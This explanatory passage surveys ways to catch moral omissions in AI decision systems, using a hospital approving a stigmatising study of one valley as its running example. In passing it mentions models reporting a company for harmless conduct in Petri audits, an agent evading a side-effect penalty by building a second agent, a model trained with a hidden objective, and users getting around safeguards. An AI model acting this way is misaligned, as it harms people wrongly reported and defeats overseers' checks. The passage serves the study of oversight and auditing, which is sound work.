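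1. Construct an altered world, μ_E, that is identical to μ until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
2. As long as *E* has not happened, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can separate them, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, *c_E*.
3. The weight of the true world is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it drops to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore probably stays among the models that the agent considers.
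4. In μ_E, an action that causes *E* is worth nothing. The agent chooses another action if one has a better worst case, and otherwise defers.

Since *c_E* is the ratio of the two weights, *c_E* *w*(μ) is the starting weight of the altered world. If that weight is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires (1 − β)/0.01 to be at most 0.05, so β must be at least 0.9995. If it is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999995.

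This is the strongest formal case for catching omissions, because nobody has to define the bad event, know that it is bad, or even think of it. The proof also covers many events at once, because it can fail only if the true world loses too much weight, and all events share that risk. With a β of 0.9995, the same 95% guarantee therefore covers every event whose altered world starts with a weight of at least 0.01.

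The agent is just as cautious about harmless novelties, such as a new make of freezer, but unlike a fixed novelty score, it can learn that they are harmless. Once the committee approves a study that uses the new freezer and the rewards stay above zero, the agent drops the altered world in which the freezer is disastrous, because that prediction was false. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring eventually approaches zero, and that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. They don't estimate how long this takes.

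### Limits of the guarantee

In the theorem, an event is a set of histories that each end with an action. For the theorem to apply, a program with limited time and memory must be able to tell from the agent's own history whether the event has just happened. No program can find the valley in the original system's record of consent, identifiability and benefit, so even an extremely pessimistic agent would approve the study.

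If the record does include home districts, the agent needs no concept of harm to a community. "All the donors come from one district" is a simple event that accompanies the harm, so caution about that event also prevents the harm. This is an advantage over methods that have to recognise what is morally important, but it is weaker when no simple event accompanies the harm. If an event takes a long program to describe, a prior that favours simple worlds gives its altered world a tiny starting weight, and protection then requires a β extremely close to 1.

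The true world must also be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then nobody can carry out the calculations. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only with very simple model classes, and hope that practical approximations will preserve its caution. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives this hope some support. It derives error margins within which an agent that uses a learned predictor still makes the same decisions about when to defer. But it includes a counterexample showing that those decisions do not guarantee that the agent avoids the event itself, and it leaves open whether trained agents meet its assumptions.

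The most serious problem in catching moral omissions is the mentor's role, because the agent asks the mentor for an action without explaining why. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, but that we might still trust the mentor not to take it by accident, because it is too complex. That is plausible for an elaborate plan to seize control of a computer network, but much less so for the valley study, where one ordinary approval is enough. A committee that had never thought about communities would probably approve the study within minutes, and that approval would become the precedent for the agent's later actions.

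The agent could do better by reporting which model produced the worst case. If it said, "I am asking because no earlier study drew all its donors from one district," the committee would have something specific to consider. The theorem doesn't require such a report.

The theorem also doesn't protect anyone from wrongs that already have a precedent. If a society's worst wrongs are mostly established practices, as the history of slavery suggests, an agent that respects precedent can continue all of them. It may even make them more common. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads brings twice the reward. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. A hospital agent could likewise start doing routinely what the committee tolerated only occasionally.

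This problem remains even if the agent stays close to what its mentor would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares two ways of keeping an optimiser close to an imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only what the evidence shows the person would never do. A pessimistic imitator rules out anything the person *might* never do, and may decline to act at all. The committee would have approved the valley study, so both imitators permit it.

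### A simpler pessimist

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious without searching for a worst case. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a huge loss is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best policy falls to −1 or below.

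Suppose the imagined loss is a permanent reward of −1,000, and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the predicted value is 1 − 1,001*p*, which reaches −1 when *p* is about 0.2%. A risk that small is therefore enough for the agent to call in the mentor, as long as every available action carries it. If only some actions carry the risk, the agent will choose one that doesn't.

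Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops exactly there. They prove that if a short program can recognise an event, the mentor will trigger it before the optimising policy does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, theirs does not weaken as the environment gets more complex. They also show how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor. A larger imagined loss makes the agent more careful but weakens the performance guarantee, which contains terms proportional to the square of the loss.

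Their agent also hands control to a mentor at random, whether or not anything looks new. The chance that a stretch of mentor control begins at step *t* is *t*^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know a safe action, not that the mentor recognise every dangerous one, but the committee does not know the safe action for the valley study.

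### Asking for help when a case is far from known ones

Both pessimistic agents depend on Bayesian calculations over enormous sets of possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distances between cases instead. In each round, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability that the round avoids catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

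The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls toward zero, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof places all possible cases on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into many sections, each with its own right answer, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in roughly 450,000 rounds. Even if each wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, the probability of getting through all the rounds safely is about 1 in 77,000.

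The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The agent keeps mistakes rare by maintaining a weighted set of candidate policies, asking the mentor at random from time to time, and lowering the weight of policies that don't match the answers. It limits the harm from each mistake with a second check. Before taking the action a policy selects, it finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor chose that action, and asks the mentor if that case is too far away. As the number of rounds grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero.

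Everything depends on a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Let *p*(*x*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in case *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in that case. For any two cases *x* and *x*′,

|*p*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *p*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the cases and *L* is a fixed number. The left-hand side is the cost of handling *x* with the answer the mentor gave for *x*′. The condition therefore requires that borrowing an answer from a similar case cost little.

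Let *x*′ be a protein study that the committee approved and *x* the valley study, with the same values for consent, identifiability and benefit. Suppose a careful committee would refuse the valley study, and that refusing is completely safe while approving has a 30% chance of doing irreparable harm. The left-hand side is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The system represents both requests identically, so the distance between them is zero, and the right-hand side is zero whatever *L* is. The condition fails, and further experience with those three features cannot make it hold. Strictly speaking, such a committee falls outside the model, in which the mentor gives identical cases the same answer.

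A committee that overlooks communities would satisfy the condition, because it approves both studies. Borrowing its answer therefore changes nothing, and the left-hand side is zero. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so the agent can match its mentor perfectly and still harm the people in the valley.

### What the algorithm has to know about similarity

Plaut and colleagues describe their algorithm as agnostic to the feature embedding, which represents cases as points in space. The algorithm works without the coordinates or *L*, as long as *some* embedding satisfies local generalisation. This might suggest that the hospital's missing feature is no obstacle, since some embedding surely records where the donors live.

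But the algorithm does need an oracle that gives the distance from the current case to the nearest relevant case in which the agent asked the mentor (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*). Those distances must come from an embedding in which local generalisation holds. The agent doesn't need the coordinates, but whatever supplies the distances must already place the valley study far from the protein study.

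Their example is a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for spots above 3 mm, an encoding by size alone would break the condition. A better encoding would treat the two spots as quite different, but someone has to know about the jump to create it. For the valley study, a person or a model has to recognise that a study of one community differs greatly from a study of scattered donors. A language model might supply some of these judgements, but its distances would leave out whatever it tends to overlook.

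The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where some actions are irreversible. The agent must do nearly as well as the mentor would have done from the same starting point, so reward lost because the agent got itself into a bad situation still counts against it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the distances between cases perfectly is akin to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built. They also describe their upper limits on the number of questions and the reward lost as only barely useful when cases have many features.

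With *n* features and *T* rounds, the upper limit on questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants, the limit for a million rounds would be about 178,000 questions with 3 features and about 720,000 with 20. Starting with a record of past decisions could lower these limits a good deal. Still, adding features to avoid omissions also makes more cases look unfamiliar.

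Plaut has also worked on a simpler response, in which a language-model agent quits. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 paper he co-wrote, which according to its title found that selectively quitting makes such agents safer. Quitting doesn't require a mentor who knows the right answer, but the agent still needs a reason to quit.

### Penalties on side effects

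Another way to protect values that nobody listed is to penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. This could work because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, a suitably chosen proxy rises and falls exactly with the person's true utility if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Optimising that proxy then does no damage. In the recommender example, the system could use up the slack, which raises utility from 16 to 19.5, but it would have to stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone, so researchers have looked for general measures of change that do not require a list.

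Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for losing options. For each possible state of the world, the agent compares how easily it can reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average reduction across all states, with increases counted as zero. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the agent is penalised even if no one told it to protect vases. In small simulated grids, the penalty led an agent to take a longer route instead of pushing a box into a corner where it could not be retrieved.

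Those experiments also showed that an agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with other people's irreversible actions, for example by stopping someone from eating their dinner. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it may undo its own good work. An agent assigned to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

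Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures options by what the agent could achieve. The agent receives some auxiliary goals that may have nothing to do with its task. If *Q_i*(*s*, *a*) is how well it could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to the average of

|*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)|.

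The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power. In a 2020 study, Turner and colleagues tested it in SafeLife, a set of game worlds with patterns that an agent can easily destroy. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects considerably while the agent still completed its tasks. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent may be able to get around the penalty by building a second agent that acts freely while the first agent's measured abilities stay the same.

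Relative reachability has the representation problem again in the valley study. If the system's description of the world doesn't include stigma, approving the study doesn't make any state in that description unreachable. A richer description would include the fact that nobody can take back a published finding, but this is true of every study the hospital approves. The penalty would have to distinguish losing the option of an unstigmatised valley from losing the option of an unpublished protein measurement, and an average over all states gives both the same weight.

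Attainable utility preservation fits the case even less well, because it measures the agent's own abilities. A finding about alcoholism could make it harder for people in the valley to get jobs or insurance without changing what the hospital's system can do. A penalty on changes to other people's options would be closer to what the committee needs. But it would require a list of the people whose options count, and the hospital's records list the donors but not their neighbours.

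## Finding omissions from outside the referral rule

All the safeguards so far start inside the system, with an unusual score, a choice it cannot explain or an action without precedent. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which a person checks the model's answer only when the model is unsure. The simplest remedy is for people to also check some of the answers the model is sure of.

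### Random review of confident decisions

Suppose a share *p* of the system's confident decisions contain an omission, and people review *n* of these decisions chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one omission is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each review of a randomly chosen case has a probability *p* of 0.001 of finding an omission, it takes about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random selection doesn't depend on how the system represents cases, so a case with an important feature the system can't represent is as likely to be chosen as any other.

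The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. If that happens with probability *d*, the share of decisions that lead to a discovery drops from *p* to *pd*:

| Chance *d* that the reviewer recognises the problem | *pd* | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | about 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | about 300,000 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

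A hospital committee that has never thought about communities is somewhere near the bottom of this table.

The calculation treats each review as an independent chance to notice a problem, but someone who misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose *d* averages 0.2 because one reviewer in five always notices harm to communities and the others never do. A single reviewer who reads 15,000 decisions has a 20% chance of finding the problem, while fifteen reviewers who read 1,000 each have an 87% chance. The hospital would therefore gain more from varied reviewers than from a larger sample, especially if some of them come from groups that did not help design the application form.

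Reviews that find no omission can also be misread as showing that omissions are rare. If 3,000 random reviews find none, the hospital can be 95% confident that *pd* is below about 0.001. But if reviewers would notice the omission in only 1% of the decisions it affects (*d* = 0.01), it could still affect 10% of all decisions. The hospital could estimate *d* by planting fictional applications with known problems among the real ones, but the estimate would cover only problems that the writer of those applications had thought of.

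### Estimating how many new kinds remain

Reviewers who keep finding new kinds of problems have reason to expect more. They can estimate the chance that the next case will raise a new kind of problem with the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If a committee reviews 400 cases and 12 kinds of problems come up only once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

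This works because each of the 400 cases can be treated as if it came after the other 399, and exactly 12 of them would then have been new. The fraction 12/400 estimates the chance of something new after 399 cases rather than 400, so it is slightly too high on average. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) puts the bias at less than 1/*n*, which here is a quarter of a percentage point.

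Random error is a bigger concern. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. For 400 cases, that is a typical error of about 4 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The guarantees that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews also require independent samples from a single distribution. A hospital that starts receiving genetic studies after years of protein studies violates that requirement just when new questions are most likely.

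The estimate counts only the kinds that reviewers can tell apart. The valley study adds nothing to the count of kinds seen once if the committee files it with 50 other genetic studies, so the estimate stays at 3%. If a member had recognised the study as a separate kind, the estimate would have been 13/400, or 3.25%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) derives the same limit for a broader measure, the total probability of all kinds of case with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Merging kinds can only increase the number of examples in each, so a coarse scheme gives a lower bound on how much is missing. In data from wearable sensors, dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 observed kinds and increased the share of the data with too few examples. In 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code, about 95% of the probability lay in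 groups with fewer than five examples. The paper uses observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives no weight to kinds that never appeared, so the 95% consists entirely of recorded diagnoses with few examples.

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, correct for this with a method that resembles betting. A simplified version tests the claim that the chance of a new failure is still at least 1%:

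1. Start with a stake of 1 and choose a bet size λ between 0 and 1.
2. After a test with no new failure, multiply the stake by 1 + 0.01λ.
3. After a new failure, multiply it by 1 − 0.99λ.
4. Reject the claim if the stake reaches 20.

If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. With λ at 0.5, reaching 20 takes about 600 tests without a new failure, and each new failure adds about 140 tests. The full algorithm averages over bet sizes and starts new bets as testing continues. On records of real coding agents, the algorithm gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

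The evaluator must supply one function to detect whether an output contains a failure and another to determine whether that failure is new, for example because no existing fix would have prevented it. If the first function returns "no failure" for every study that stigmatizes a community, the stake grows after each one. The developer could then certify that new failures are rare while approving a harmful study every week.

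### Paying people to find confident errors

Random review is wasteful when errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. The reviewer would also find around 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged.

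Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. In early designs, workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, and many submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some claimed the classifier was wrong about every page. In the final version, workers received immediate feedback and searched for one type of error at a time. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents.

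For comparison, other people checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of these pages and 27% of the pages that players submitted. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 16% and 25%. A quarter of the errors that players found were pages the classifier had judged harmless with 100% confidence. The players' errors also formed coherent groups, since a new model could learn to recognise them. That model did poorly on the errors from the ordinary check, so the two methods were apparently finding different weaknesses.

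Attenberg and colleagues assume that the truth about a page "would not be in dispute if known". They mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real kinds of hate speech that designers often overlook because they are rare. A person who checks a submitted page can still recognise hatred of dwarves at once. A hospital could run the same game and pay for fictional applications that its system would confidently approve but should not. Someone from the valley might quickly submit the winning entry. The committee would then have to accept that harm to neighbours is a reason to refuse a study, so the game should also require players to explain their entries.

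Showing players how the system decides would help. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, an algorithm learns simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, and crowd workers receive one of these rules as a challenge. The hospital's rule might be "approve if consent is broad, the samples are coded and the benefit is high." A person reading it could notice that it mentions only the donors. That omission seems easier to notice in a rule than in one application among thousands.

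### Searching automatically

The search that Lakkaraju and colleagues designed uses people only to supply correct answers. It sorts the model's confident cases into groups of similar ones, without knowing each group's error rate, and samples more from the groups where it finds errors. In their test with cats and dogs, it soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training set lacked, and spent less time on white cats, which the model could already classify. Across four datasets, the errors were more concentrated in a few groups than they would have been in random groups of the same sizes, with entropy 32–37% lower.

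This search earns the same reward for a hundred nearly identical errors as for a hundred different ones. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best policy under that reward kept returning tabby cats near what looked like a cage. They proposed a measure that rewards variety:

*U* = ∑ *c*(*x*) max sim(*x*, *q*).

The sum runs over all confident cases *x*, *c*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer, and the maximum picks the discovered error *q* most similar to *x*. A second picture of the same tabby adds almost nothing to *U*, while an error in an unexplored area adds a lot. A search designed for this measure scored 24–46% higher on it than the slot-machine method. On average, it reached 60.9% of the score of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance.

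Maurer and Bennette (2019), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran the comparison on the same four datasets and got a result less favourable to Bansal and Weld's search. Checking the cases where the model was least confident gave higher values of *U* than the search did. *U* rewards finding errors that lie near confident cases, even if the model had low confidence in its predictions for those errors.

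Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, also object to the usual definition of a confident error, which in these studies starts at 65% confidence. A model that is 65% confident should be wrong about 35% of the time, so many of the errors found this way are to be expected. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's stated confidence. If the hospital checks 100 approvals made with 98% confidence, it should expect 2 errors. Finding 10 would give a ratio of 5 and suggest a blind spot.

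To find such errors, Bennette and colleagues looked for images whose label changed after a smaller alteration than the model's confidence would suggest. This works for predictions that rest on fragile evidence. The approval of the valley study doesn't, because its consent, coding and benefit are all clearly satisfactory, and small changes to them wouldn't change the decision.

Once people have found an error, they can use it to guess at others. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked people and GPT-3.5, a language model, to explain why a smaller model had misread a text, suggest another possible cause of failure on the same topic, and provide new training examples of both. Retraining on the human examples reduced confident errors by 15.78% on average, and retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced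 them by 22.37% at less than a tenth of the cost. After one complaint about the valley, a language model might similarly suggest studies of a single family or a religious minority.

All these automatic searches take their categories from the dataset's labels. If the committee provides the answers and approves every community study, the search will record no errors among those studies and move on.

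### Letting categories emerge from the data

Researchers can also look for patterns without starting from a list of errors. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, does this for conversations with Claude, the company's language model. Claude summarises each conversation by answering a question such as what task the user wanted done. An algorithm groups similar summaries, and Claude names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few users. In a million conversations, Clio found uses that few people would have listed in advance, such as interpreting dreams and preparing for disasters.

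*Values in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, used a similar approach to list the values that Claude expressed. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations, kept about 308,000 that involved subjective judgement, and found 3,307 distinct values. A few, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were values Anthropic had not intended, and most of these came from conversations in which users had got around the model's safeguards. The researchers did not need to suspect this pattern beforehand to find it.

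The model names the groups, but people choose the question that the summaries answer. If the hospital asked what each application would study, the valley study would probably end up under "genetics of addiction". If it asked whom each finding would describe, a group called "residents of one place" might appear, but the hospital would already need some idea of what was missing to choose that question. The privacy rule could also leave out a harm that affects only a few people.

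A list of the values a model expresses cannot directly show which values are absent. But *Values in the Wild* also recorded the values that users expressed, so the two could be compared. If people who write about medical research often mention their family or home town and the model's replies rarely do, the model may be omitting a relevant value. A person could investigate that difference without having thought of communities first.

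Sparse autoencoders find patterns at a lower level, in the numbers that represent a text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each representation *x* with many features, only a few of them active at a time. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ ∑ |*a_i*|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x* from the features and *a_i* is the activity of feature *i*. The first term preserves information, and the second keeps most features at zero. No one labels the features in advance. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

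Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Their related system, HypotheSAEs, selects the features that best predict an outcome and uses a language model to describe each in words. On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods, including new ones about partisan differences in speeches to the US Congress.

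The features the hospital finds depend on the outcome it chooses to predict. If it looked for features that predict the committee's refusals, it would not find communities, because the committee never refused a study for that reason. It could instead look for features that predict which donors later withdraw their samples. The donors' behaviour would then determine which features matter, and the committee would only have to read the results. The method can still find only what the representation contains, and training may drop a rare feature because it contributes little to the reconstruction.

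Automated auditing uses one model to test another. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a third model scores the conversations. A trial on 14 models, which started from 111 written instructions, found some unexpected behaviour. For example, some models reported a company for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. But people wrote the instructions and the list of qualities to score, so a problem that neither covers will be found only if someone reads the conversations and notices it.

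In a blind auditing test in early 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. This comes close to testing whether auditors can find something they have no name for. But the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas the hospital's committee would not know that about its own system.

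### Critics and debate

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained one, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. Raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs, but it also reported problems that did not exist.

A critic could help find omissions because it is usually easier to recognise a consideration than to think of it. Suppose a committee member who reads the valley study alone has a 1% chance of noticing the neighbours. If a critic has a 30% chance of mentioning them and the committee then accepts the point half the time, the chance rises to 15%. If 1 decision in 1,000 contains an omission, a 95% chance of finding one would then take about 20,000 reviews instead of about 300,000. The hospital would have to run the critic on approvals that the system was sure about.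 If the critic reviewed only the cases referred to the committee, it would never see the valley study.

Debate gives two models opposite sides and lets a person or another model judge. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read but the debaters could quote. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The questions had definite answers, and the judges already had the concepts they needed to understand the evidence.

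Debate is attractive for value questions mainly because it makes one side look for problems. A model told to argue against the valley study cannot object on grounds of consent or privacy, because the study handles both properly, so it has to look for something else, and the neighbours are an obvious candidate. The same pressure produces weak objections to harmless studies, so the committee would need to judge each argument on its merits, and it may dismiss a good one because it sounds unfamiliar.

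Critics and debaters may also share the first model's gaps. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. They found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models trained on similar texts probably also overlook similar moral considerations, although the study did not test this.

Comparing two critics' lists of problems can make them look more complete than they are. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent counts. If one critic finds 20 kinds of problem, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the same method gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the critics have found 25, so about 5 remain. But if both critics tend to miss the same kinds of problem, the overlap is larger and the estimate smaller. With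 15 on both lists, the estimate is 20, which would mean the critics had found everything. Considerations that neither critic can recognise don't affect any of these numbers.

### Complaint and appeal

A complaint can begin with someone who has never seen the system's description of the case. Carletta Tilousi could object without Arizona State University having a category for her objection. People in the valley would likewise know about their own jobs, insurance and reputations, whatever the hospital's application form includes.

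But a harm can go unreported for many reasons. In the early 1980s, the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described the path to a dispute as "naming, blaming, claiming". A person has to see that she has been injured, hold somebody responsible, and ask for a remedy, and most injuries never reach the last step.

Suppose the finding about alcoholism harms 500 people in the valley. If 10% of them hear of the study, 20% of those connect it with what has happened to them, and 5% of those complain, the expected number of complaints is 0.5. Assuming people act independently, the chance of at least one complaint is about 39%. If the hospital informed every household about the study, the expected number would rise to 5 and the chance of at least one to more than 99%. Telling people about a decision can therefore help much more than a better complaint form. Talking to one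 another may also help, as it did for the women in Ithaca.

Even people who receive a formal refusal seldom challenge it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023. The insurers reversed 81.7% of the decisions that were appealed. An insurer that counted only appeals would greatly underestimate how many of its refusals would be overturned if challenged, though the appealed cases are probably stronger than average.

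Appeals are even less likely to catch a wrongful approval. A research team has reason to appeal if the hospital refuses its application, but not if the hospital approves it. The neighbours are not party to the decision and may not know about it. A right of appeal limited to applicants would therefore mostly correct excessive caution. To catch the valley study, the hospital would have to accept complaints from anyone affected, including people who have never given blood.

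A complaint that does arrive may have to fit the same categories that caused the omission. If the hospital's form offers only "consent", "privacy" and "other", a resident who writes that the study has shamed her village will probably end up under "privacy" or "other". Hermeneutical injustice can enter a complaints procedure this way, because the people with the least influence over the categories have the most trouble fitting their complaints into them. The hospital should at least keep the original words and have someone from outside regularly read the complaints under "other" as a group. If a language model sorts the complaints, it should also pass on a random sample of those it sorted with confidence.

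Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily change the rule either. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights. From 2017, members of an appeal tribunal ruled that such debts had no proper legal basis. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, where they would have become public, and kept the method in general use until late 2019. The objection was familiar and officials had heard it, so this was a different kind of failure from the omission in the valley study. But it shows that complaints need to reach people who can change the system's features, as well as people who can reverse a single decision.

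Relying on complaints also favors people with time, money and confidence. A drug company could flood the hospital with objections to a rival's studies, while animals and future people cannot object and depend on someone to speak for them. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how serious a problem is. One complaint describing a harm nobody had considered may be more useful to the hospital than a hundred about slow replies.

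Most complaints come after the harm, and nobody can take back a published finding about a valley. For studies like this, the hospital could announce each approval in the places the donors come from and wait thirty days before releasing the samples. This would delay even harmless studies a little, but the committee would not need to anticipate the residents' objections.
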